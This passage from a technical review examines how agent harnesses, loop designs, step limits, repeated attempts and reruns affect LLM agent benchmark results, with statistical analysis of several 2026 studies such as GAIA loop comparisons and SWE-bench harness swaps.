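The models have equal averages, so both values of α are zero. The loops differ slightly, with β at +1 for loop 1 and −1 for loop 2. Without an interaction, model A would score 55 + 0 + 1 = 56 in loop 1. It actually scores 60, so the interaction is +4. The interaction is also +4 for model B in loop 2, and −4 for the other two combinations. An evaluator who used only one loop would report an 8-point lead, for A in loop 1 or for B in loop 2.

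The squared deviations from 55 sum to 25 + 25 + 9 + 9 = 68. The models account for 0 of this, the loops for 4, and the interaction for 64, or 94%. But with a single run in each cell, we can't distinguish the interaction from ε. If each score came from 100 tasks, its standard error would be about 5 points, and chance could easily produce a table like this one.

### Results from MedicalHarness

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 tasks with three seeds. The tasks covered clinical calculations, searches of long patient histories, data workflows such as screening patients for trials, and hospital administration in a browser.

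| Share of variation (%) | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Wang and colleagues put the combined share of the harness and the interaction at about a quarter. This is probably too high, because random differences between runs also inflate the other three columns. With M models, H harnesses and S runs per pair, chance alone adds to the interaction share, on average, a fraction

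(M − 1)(H − 1) / [MH(S − 1)] = 16/50 = 0.32

of the rerun share. That is about 6 of the 12 points in the average row, and 13 of the 14 points for data workflows. After a smaller correction to the harness share, the combined share falls to about 17%.

No harness was best for every model. The best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both the model was GPT-OSS-120B and the best harness was Claude Code. On the calculations and patient histories, the harnesses differed mainly in how often a run ended with an answer. For a given model, answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness answered, the scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

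Wang and colleagues also built a ReAct-style loop in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks by 18 points but left Qwen3.6-35B's unchanged. γ measures this kind of difference. Removing summaries of old turns lowered both models' success rates on these tasks, by 17 and 39 points respectively, because most runs then exceeded the input limit, which was lower than the models' full context windows. In the original comparison, summarisation occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs.

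### Why other estimates differ so much

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per model-harness pair. The variance between harnesses for a given model was on average 7.8 times the variance between models in a given harness.

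The design favoured this result because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed greatly. The simplest harness only appended every step to the context. The most elaborate also compressed the history, retried failed calls, checked each step and could return to an earlier state, and it scored 8.5 to 13 points higher. The formula above attributes 88% of the variation in their average scores to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model. The 7.8 ratio is less extreme than these shares suggest because, as Wang and colleagues prove, both variances in it include the interaction. In the invented example, the ratio is 17/16, close to one, even though the models' averages are identical.

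Studies with a wider range of models find the reverse. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness and in its developer's own. After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large gap was inevitable.

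Many models on public leaderboards appear in only one harness, so the data cannot show whether a high score comes from the model or the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Across all the runs, it attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pairing. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate their effects, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These estimates are highly uncertain because the runs covered only ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the harness share runs from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with much better overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

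A small interaction share can still affect a ranking. Bulut's data include old and new models whose abilities differ greatly, so even 5% of the total variation may exceed the gap between two leading models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, in submissions to the same leaderboard, one company's harness solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than another harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Subtracting a fixed allowance for the better harness would therefore misjudge at least one of the models.

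### Comparing models and comparing complete agents

How much the harness should count depends on what the evaluator is comparing. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state what belongs to the competitor and whether everything else stays fixed or varies.

| Question | Treatment of the harness | Claim that the scores support |
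|---|---|---|
| Which model does better? | Same for every model | Model A beat model B in this harness |
| Which complete agent does better? | Part of each competitor | Agent A beat agent B under these rules |
| Does a model comparison hold up elsewhere? | Varied over a list chosen in advance | The scores ranged from x to y across these harnesses |

Suppose one entry scores 62 and another 58. If both used the same ReAct loop, the scores are evidence of how well the two models perform in that loop. But if the entries are the best agents that two companies could build, the difference is between whole agents, and the winner may have the weaker model. Zhu and colleagues recommend ranking models and agents separately. They also point out that a commercial agent can be a poor common harness for comparing models, because its developers may have designed it around one of them.

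The same reasoning applies when a benchmark's software changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest running the same few models on both the old and new versions before combining the results. If all the scores shift by a similar amount and the models' ranking stays the same, the two sets of results can form one linked series. A fix that affects only one company's models, such as one Inspect made to compaction, could fail this test.

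### Disclosing the harness or locking it

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score should come with a "Harness Card" covering seven areas:

- **Execution:** the computing environment, network access, and limits on time and steps.
- **Tools:** their descriptions and error messages.
- **Context:** the rules for keeping, shortening and retrieving earlier text.
- **Scheduling:** the loop, retries and stopping rule.
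- **Observability:** the logs and other records of each run.
- **Verification:** any checks on the model's output.
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action.

Readers can see from a card that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much the difference affected the scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can use the same harness for every model or vary the harness systematically. The smallest systematic design tests two models, each in the same two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grading throughout. It should include repeated runs, since otherwise it has the same weakness as the invented example.

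Locking is much cheaper, and the ranking it produces often holds in other harnesses. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without using any runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three leading models kept the same order on 36 AI research tasks in a shared harness, their developers' own harnesses and an open-source one. But even with a correlation of 0.95 across models of very different ability, models close in ability can still swap ranks, as they did in the nine-cell comparison by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

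The case against locking the harness is strongest when training has adapted a model to a particular one. *CoTrace* (2026) describes models trained alongside changing harnesses. In a simple harness shared by all three versions, one trained version solved 24.7% of a set of software tasks, at least ten points less than the other two. In the harness chosen for it during training, it solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended without a proposed fix fell from 155 to 64. An evaluator who had only the first result would think the training had produced a much weaker model.

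Letting every developer use its own harness doesn't solve the problem. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compared developers' own harnesses with two shared ones. The developers' harnesses won only 10 of 20 comparisons with one shared harness and 6 of 20 with the other. When they do score higher, some of the advantage may come from instructions that a shared harness could include. In *ClawsBench* (2026), developers' own harnesses beat a shared one by 2 to 29 points on office tasks, but the gap shrank to 6 points or less when every model received explicit guidance and task-specific instructions.

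As a compromise, Bulut recommends running every new model in one reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness. A zero-shot ReAct loop is a natural choice for the reference, as long as evaluators name the loop and its version in the published ranking. Separating top models with close scores would still require a second harness and repeated runs.

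## Controlled comparisons of ReAct with other loop designs

Papers that introduce a new agent usually report that it beats a ReAct loop. But besides a different loop, the new agent often has better tools, a larger budget or more attempts at each task. To credit a gain to loop design, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult.

### Three loops on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three loops with five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace pre-registered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. All three agents ran in Inspect:

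- **ReAct:** the default GAIA agent from Inspect's collection of benchmarks.
- **Planner-actor-rater:** one model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a full plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that contains the plan.

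The models attempted 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. With three attempts per question, there were 6,255 planned runs, of which 5,907 finished without a technical error. The percentages below are averages over the three attempts, with technical errors counted as wrong answers. PAR stands for planner-actor-rater and PTE for planner-then-executor.

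| Model | Level 1: ReAct | PAR | PTE | Level 2: ReAct | PAR | PTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 76.1 | 70.4 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

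Starace made four predictions and judged them as follows:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| For at least one model, the best and worst loops differ by 10 points or more at Level 1 | Supported, with a gap of 23 points for Haiku |
| Stronger models are less sensitive to the choice of loop | Rejected, because Opus had the largest gap at Level 2 |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Supported only for the Claude models |
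| Planner-then-executor has its advantage on questions that come with files | Rejected |

Haiku's 23-point gap at Level 1 shows that the choice of loop can matter a great deal, but ReAct tied for first place there. The gap came from Haiku's poor result with planner-then-executor. This is a reason to be cautious about elaborate loops, but it doesn't suggest that ReAct scores underestimate Haiku's ability.

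For GPT-5.5 the gaps were only 3.8 points at Level 1 and 5.8 at Level 2. Starace notes that the confidence intervals for these gaps exclude zero, but a gap between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative, so this means little. The gap is half the sum of the three pairwise differences:

gap = ½ (|d₁₂| + |d₁₃| + |d₂₃|)

Starace's intervals imply standard errors of roughly 3.9, 3.8 and 2.5 points for the three loops' scores at Level 2. If the loops were equally good, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points between two of them, since a chance difference averages about 0.8 times the standard error of that difference. GPT-5.5's results are therefore compatible with the three loops being equally good.

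The comparison was not a fair test of the prediction about files. Only 16 questions came with a document. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all of the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so a planner could not improve their scores. Haiku failed most of those same Level 2 questions with planner-then-executor. Of the ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it, and five were inconclusive. The supporting result came from Opus at Level 1 and disappeared once Starace removed runs spoiled by a software defect.

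### A defect that hit only two of the loops

Starace's headline figure is a 28-point difference in Opus's Level 2 accuracy from the choice of loop alone, but the gap in the table above is 14 points. The two figures differ because 314 runs with the Claude models, all in the two planning loops, ended in the same technical error. When an agent tried to fetch certain web pages, Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. The ReAct agent used a different browsing tool and never had this error.

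Starace analysed the results in three ways, which give these gaps between the best and worst loop at Level 2:

| Model | Errors counted as wrong | Affected runs dropped | Shared questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

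The "shared questions" analysis doesn't fix the defect, because it only removes questions that at least one combination of model and loop never completed. It still counts the remaining technical errors as wrong, which is why its results are so close to those in the first column.

For Opus, counting the errors as wrong understates the planner-actor-rater loop's accuracy, because it treats 43 of the 258 runs as failures when many would surely have succeeded. Starace traces the error to runs in which compaction had already removed the web address from the context. Those runs were long, so they probably involved harder questions than average, and dropping them overstates the planning loops' accuracy. Without the defect, the gap would probably have been between 14 and 28 points.

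Comparing only the first round of attempts would narrow this range. It would avoid the defect, since all of Opus's affected runs came from the second and third rounds, and would still cover all 86 questions.

### How much of the 28 points comes from the loop

Even without the defect, the gap would not measure the effect of loop design, as Starace acknowledges, because the agents had different tools. The plan was to give all three the same set, but the ReAct agent kept its original command line, Python and a browser it had to navigate page by page. The other two agents had a web search tool instead of the browser, plus a text editor. On questions that depend on finding facts online, a search tool could easily raise an agent's score by many points.

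Only planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. For Opus at Level 2, their scores differ by 4.3 points with errors counted as wrong and by 1.3 points with the affected runs dropped, and either difference could be chance. So about one of the 28 points is a difference between loops with the same tools. The other 27 separate ReAct from both planning loops and combine the effects of the loop, the tools, the prompts and the dropped runs. The ReAct loop itself could account for anywhere from none to most of those 27 points.

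The missing control would repeat Opus's 258 ReAct runs at Level 2 with the search tool and the text editor. The original runs cost about $82, so the repeat should cost a similar amount.

Planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5, and Starace concludes that whether the extra structure helps depends on the model's family. However, Inspect's search tool uses each provider's own search service where one exists, so replacing the browser gave each company's models a different new tool. The pattern could instead reflect the quality of those services.

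Some of the differences in behaviour have the same problem. At Level 2, agents made 22.0 tool calls per run with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. Planning may reduce the number of calls, but navigating several pages in a browser also takes more calls than a search.

Starace also reports that runs with a tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with planner-actor-rater, compared with 38% with ReAct. The 57% is an average over models, and Haiku had only one such run, which succeeded. For GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet, which had runs with tool errors in every loop, the averages are 40% for ReAct, 43% for planner-actor-rater and 57% for planner-then-executor. These averages give little sign that the rater helped agents recover. The higher figure for planner-then-executor may just reflect its better overall accuracy.

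Another limitation is that all models ran with internal reasoning off, although the pre-registered plan was to have it on. This kept the comparison even but may have favoured the planning loops. A planning step makes the model reason before it acts, so it may help much less when the model already reasons before each call.

### Where the tools did match

The two planning loops can be compared fairly with each other, and this comparison is the study's best evidence that loop design matters. Haiku scored 23 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor at Level 1, and 20 points higher at Level 2. Gemini instead scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor at Level 2. None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. For the other three models, neither loop was clearly better at either level.

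The effect of the harness therefore depends on the model even when the tools are the same. The rejected prediction about stronger models also looks more plausible when the comparison is limited to loops with the same tools. Among those loops, the weakest model was by far the most sensitive to the choice of loop, and Gemini at Level 2 was the only strong model that did clearly better with one loop than another. Opus looks highly sensitive only when compared with the ReAct agent, which has different tools.

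It is unclear why Haiku did so badly with planner-then-executor. Perhaps its first plan was often poor and the loop had no way to revise it. Haiku may also have lost some correct answers to stray text, because the executor has only an instruction to return the bare value. In planner-actor-rater, the actor submits its answer through a dedicated tool and the rater checks the format.

### Exchanging one module at a time

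Whole agents can differ in several ways at once, which can make it hard to tell which difference affected the results. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds every agent from the same slots for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. Each module has to accept and return data in a fixed form, so the experimenters can replace one without rewriting the others. "ReAct" here is one option for the reasoning slot, and every configuration runs in a loop, even when it uses another reasoning method.

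Their main test, DeliveryBench, simulates a courier who has to plan routes, meet deadlines and manage limited resources. The score is hourly profit. With GPT-5 mini, changing only the memory module had a large effect:

| Reasoning module | Basic memory | MemoryBank |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.54 | 30.67 |
| Plan-and-Solve (plan first, then act) | 6.18 | 26.78 |

Basic memory returns raw observations from earlier in the run. MemoryBank adds summaries of experience and more general lessons about the environment. Switching from basic memory to MemoryBank raised profit by more than 20 with either reasoning method, while switching between ReAct and planning before acting changed profit by less than 4. Researchers who compared a ReAct agent using basic memory with a planning agent using MemoryBank would have found a gain of 18 and might well have attributed it to planning.

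The benefit of memory depends on the model too. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, MemoryBank raised ReAct's profit only from 0.00 to 2.90. After the model was trained by reinforcement learning without such a memory, adding MemoryBank lowered profit from 5.62 to 4.03. After training in which the model regularly summarised its own history, MemoryBank raised profit from 5.83 to 7.07. A module can evidently look useless because the model has not learned to use it.

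The profits for GPT-5 mini are averages of three runs, enough to show the effect of MemoryBank but too few to rank ReAct against Plan-and-Solve. On the other three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report success rates, which can be coarse when a benchmark has few tasks. MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, has ten tasks, so one more success raises the success rate by ten percentage points unless each task is run many times. Small differences between modules on such a benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

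### Building a matched ReAct baseline

A fair comparison between ReAct and another loop needs the same model and tasks, and it also has to match:

- **Tools and information:** both agents have the same tools, with the same descriptions, and start with the same facts.
- **Budget:** both may use the same number of tokens and steps in total, counting every planner, rater and helper.
- **Tuning:** the developers spend equal effort on both sets of prompts and settings, using tasks that are not in the test.
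- **Feedback:** both have the same opportunity to practise and the same signals of success or failure.
- **Attempts:** both have the same number of tries and the same rule for choosing the final answer.

Few published baselines meet all of these conditions, but a good design can show which ones account for a gain. Chandra and colleagues used ReAct as a baseline for an agent that learns by practicing on their physics puzzles. After each batch of practice puzzles, a second model call turns the agent's successes and failures into short written skills. The agent then attempts new puzzles with those skills in its prompt. Both agents used the same model, tools and turn limit.

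On the catapult level, ReAct solved 11% of the new puzzles and the agent with skills solved 82.7%. ReAct had no practice, so the 72-point gap combines the effects of practising and writing skills. Chandra and colleagues separated these effects with another baseline, which also practised but only retrieved records of earlier runs. It solved 62.9%. About 52 of the 72 points therefore came with practice and a plain memory of it. The other 20 came with the new way of distilling experience and are the better measure of what their method adds.

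In Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFugue*, the new system is a team of agents that work on the same question and share notes through a common hub. The ReAct baseline had the same tools. The budget, however, was equal per agent, so a team of two could use twice as much as a single ReAct agent. Two other multi-agent systems had the same allowance as the new team. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the accuracies were:

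| System | DeepSeek-v4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.5-35B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ReAct agent | 56.2 | 36.0 |
| Two agents that search in parallel under a coordinator | 59.0 | 44.5 |
| Two agents in a swarm that creates and assigns subtasks | 56.2 | 45.2 |
| AgentFugue with two agents | 71.2 | 50.0 |

With DeepSeek, the note-sharing system beats ReAct by 15 points and the other two-agent systems by most of that margin, so sharing notes probably did help. With Qwen, it beats ReAct by 14 points but the other two-agent systems by only 5, which could be chance with 200 questions. The main comparison lacks an obvious control, two independent ReAct runs with the same rule for choosing between their answers.

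Hu and colleagues also trained the hub's model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving the task, while the ReAct agent received no comparable training. However, they kept the hub's original context budget in their main results instead of switching to a smaller one that scored higher on the test in a later experiment.

Budgets can also differ unintentionally. In the GAIA study, Opus's planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2 cost 1.9 times as much as its ReAct runs. For Gemini, planner-then-executor cost about 40% less than ReAct and was 17 points more accurate. Reporting cost alongside accuracy makes these differences easy to see, but it does not show how the cheaper agent would have performed with a larger budget.

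### A step limit can decide the result

Giving two agents the same number of steps does not make a comparison fair if the limit is too low for one of them. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Models had to write a missing method in Django, a web framework, and passed if the code satisfied Django's own tests. In one condition the model answered in a single reply, and in the other it worked in the harness of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and could submit only once. When the agent reached the step limit, the harness submitted whatever the agent had.

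| Model | Single reply (%) | 10 steps (%) | 75 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 | – |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 | – |

The SWE-agent-LM models are Qwen models trained further on runs of this agent. The loop appears to lower the larger SWE-agent-LM model's score by 27 points when limited to ten steps. With 75 steps the drop is 3 points, which could be chance on a test of 359 methods. The step limit also changes how the models compare. The 32B version with extra training beats the original by 2.5 points in a single reply, but by 31 in the ten-step loop. Some of that lead may arise only because it needs fewer steps in a harness it was trained on. Running the original model with 75 steps would test this.

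The two conditions also gave the model different information. The single-reply prompt contained the source file, while the agent received only its location and had to use steps to open and read it. Shibaev and colleagues infer that some tasks are better solved without an agent loop. That seems right for tasks like this one, where everything relevant fits in the prompt and exploring the repository adds little.

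The physics puzzles may involve a similar effect. At the catapult level, ReAct used an average of 23.1 of its 25 turns, so most of its failures probably came when it reached the turn limit. The agent with written skills used 12.5. The skills made the agent much faster, but ReAct's score of 11% might rise with more turns. Plotting accuracy at several turn limits would show whether a new loop solves more tasks or just solves the same tasks sooner.

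### Several attempts and a signal of success

Some agents try a task, find out whether they succeeded, and try again if they failed. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on one try. With k independent tries and a reliable signal of success, the probability of solving it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a ReAct loop has a 40% chance of success on each independent try (p = 0.4), the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds (k = 3) is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, with no change to the model, prompt or control flow. A paper that gives its own agent three such tries and ReAct only one could therefore report a gain of 38 points even if its loop is no better than ReAct.

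In practice the gain is usually smaller, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent solves half the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its single-try average is still 40%. With three tries, it solves 97.3% of the easier half and 27.1% of the harder half, or 62.2% overall. The formula's 78.4% is the most that three independent tries can achieve with a 40% single-try average.

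Without the signal, the agent has to choose among its answers, and most of the gain disappears. Picking one of the three at random gives 40% again. Suppose instead that it takes any answer that appears at least twice, and picks at random if all three differ. At least two tries are right with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

Exactly one of the three tries is right with probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 43.2%. If the two wrong answers are always different, the random pick finds the right one a third of the time, which adds 14.4 percentage points and brings the total to 49.6%. If they are always the same, the wrong answer wins the vote and the total stays at 35.2%, below the 40% rate for a single try.

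In one matched-baseline experiment, Hu and colleagues had their team submit the answer of the agent that reported the most confidence. The team's accuracy was consistently lower than the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly, so reporting that share as the team's accuracy would have overstated it. In another, Chandra and colleagues kept their agent's skills fixed and varied the feedback it received. Across two puzzle levels, its average solve rate was 45% with extended reasoning but no feedback, and 90% when it learned only whether each placement had worked.

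A reported success rate may also allow several tries per game. For Mastermind, a code-breaking game, Chandra and colleagues count a success if the agent wins at least one of three episodes. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B scored 68.3% without skills and 88.3% with them. If the episodes were independent and all games equally hard, the rates for a single episode would be about 32% and 51%. The comparison is still fair because both agents had three episodes, but these scores are not comparable with single-try results from other papers.

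Whether the signal is legitimate depends on the task. A programmer can run a project's tests, so an agent may reasonably do the same. If only the grader can tell whether an answer is right, passing that information to the agent gives it help it would not have in real use. The rater in the GAIA study doesn't raise this problem, since it is the same model as the agent and has no access to the reference answer, but its extra rounds still count towards the budget.

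### Safety benchmarks and the format of the question

The largest of these comparisons, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found that a ReAct loop had almost no effect on average. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses. The analysis included 60,112 of the 62,808 runs.

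| Harness | What it does | Change in safety score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Up to five rounds with three simple tools | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A critic reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts and combines the partial answers | −7.3 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat effects within 2 points of zero as equivalent to no effect, and both ReAct and the critic met that standard. But the ReAct result is weak evidence about agents on long tasks. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt itself. The harness called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct runs contained one. In the other three-quarters, the model replied once to a slightly different prompt.

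Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce did worse because the step that split them usually dropped the answer options. The model answered the parts as open questions and had to match the results to the options afterwards. This problem has little to do with dividing up work. Question format also affects scores on these benchmarks without a harness. When Gringras turned multiple-choice items into open questions, safety scores rose by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 on sycophancy. Part of that change may come from the scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones.

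A follow-up experiment held the format constant and used a harness that gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers. With multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. With open questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. The harness therefore made almost no difference on average. This supports dropped answer options as the main cause of the 7.3-point loss but does not prove it, because the follow-up harness also differed from map-reduce in not splitting the task.

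The models differ widely around these averages. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic with map-reduce and lost 16.8 points, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Across all six models and four set-ups, the models resisted the user's view in 34.5% of answers, almost the same as the 33.8% for direct questions.

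## Repeated runs: separating a harness effect from chance

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice, with nothing changed, usually solves a slightly different set each time. A gap between two harnesses therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how much one harness's results vary between identical runs. Most comparisons don't measure this variation, but Liu and Han (2026) built their study, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, around measuring it.

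### Swapping the harness and running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, with separate tools for reading and editing files, long system prompts and automatic compaction. mini-SWE-agent is the closest of the three to a bare ReAct loop. Its only tool is a command line, and it trims long outputs but otherwise keeps adding to the context until the model finishes or the context overflows.

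The table shows how many of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks each combination solved. Where there are several numbers, the later ones are reruns.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
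| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness was best for most models. A single run can be misleading. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, an 11-point lead, but each of the three harnesses solved 24 tasks in the second.

Liu and Han then compared flip rates, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs. At the median, a rerun and a harness swap each flipped 13% of the hard tasks, and a model change flipped 26%. The Claude models' reruns agreed unusually closely, and without them the medians were 16% for reruns and 13% for harness swaps.

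Equal flip rates don't show that the harness has no effect. Suppose one harness solves a task with probability p and another with probability q. Two runs of the first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

which exceeds the average of the two rerun probabilities by exactly (p − q)². If a better harness raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task, a swap would flip only one more task in a hundred than a rerun. If it instead always solved a tenth of the tasks that the other always failed, the flip rate would rise by ten points. The 13% figures therefore count against a harness that reliably wins particular tasks, but they say little about a modest gain spread over many.

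A direct search for such reliable wins also found none. With the two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses disagreed on the same task in both rounds of runs in 12 cases. The same harness won both times in five of those cases, about as often as coin tosses would give.

### McNemar's test and the smallest detectable gain

To find a gain spread over many tasks, an evaluator has to compare pass rates. McNemar's test does this for two runs on the same tasks. It uses only the tasks where the two runs differ, which are the b tasks that only the first harness solved and the c tasks that only the second solved. If the harnesses are equally good, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results.

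At least six disagreements are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold. With five, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.063. With six, a 6–0 split has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, but a 5–1 split has 0.22. A 13% flip rate on 45 tasks produces about six disagreements.

The difference in pass rates is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of tasks. If the harnesses are equally good and the flip rate is f, the standard error of this difference is

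√(f / n)

With a flip rate of f = 0.13, the standard error is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. A real gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected four times in five at the 5% threshold. On 445 tasks, that is 4.8 points, close to the 5.2 that Liu and Han calculate with the exact test and a slightly higher flip rate.

On 45 tasks the formula gives 15 points, but two runs that disagree on 13% of tasks can't differ by more than 13 points. The exact calculation shows that no gain has an 80% chance of being detected at this flip rate. Even the maximum gain of 13 points would be detected only about half the time.

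Running each harness k times reduces the standard error to √(f / kn) if the flips are all due to chance.

| Design | Standard error (points) | Gain detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 45 tasks, one run per harness | 5.4 | None |
| 45 tasks, ten runs per harness | 1.7 | About 5 points |
| 445 tasks, one run per harness | 1.7 | About 5 points |
| 445 tasks, six runs per harness | 0.7 | About 2 points |

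Ten runs on 45 tasks give as precise an estimate as one run on 445 tasks, but only of performance on those 45. An evaluator who wants to generalise to other work gains more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones.

McNemar's test already allows for ordinary differences between runs, since chance changes in task results are equally likely to go in either direction. It doesn't allow for anything that affects a whole run, such as a change on the model's server, or for a researcher who tests many pairs and reports the most striking result. Liu and Han's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks show why a rerun is still useful. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, with a p-value of 0.024 after correction for three comparisons. Over both runs, the difference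 was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Results on the larger set

Liu and Han ran four models on 447 further tasks, of which they could score about 445. For Claude Opus 5.5, the comparison covers the 391 tasks that it completed in all three harnesses. The differences in pass rate, in points, were:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
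|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

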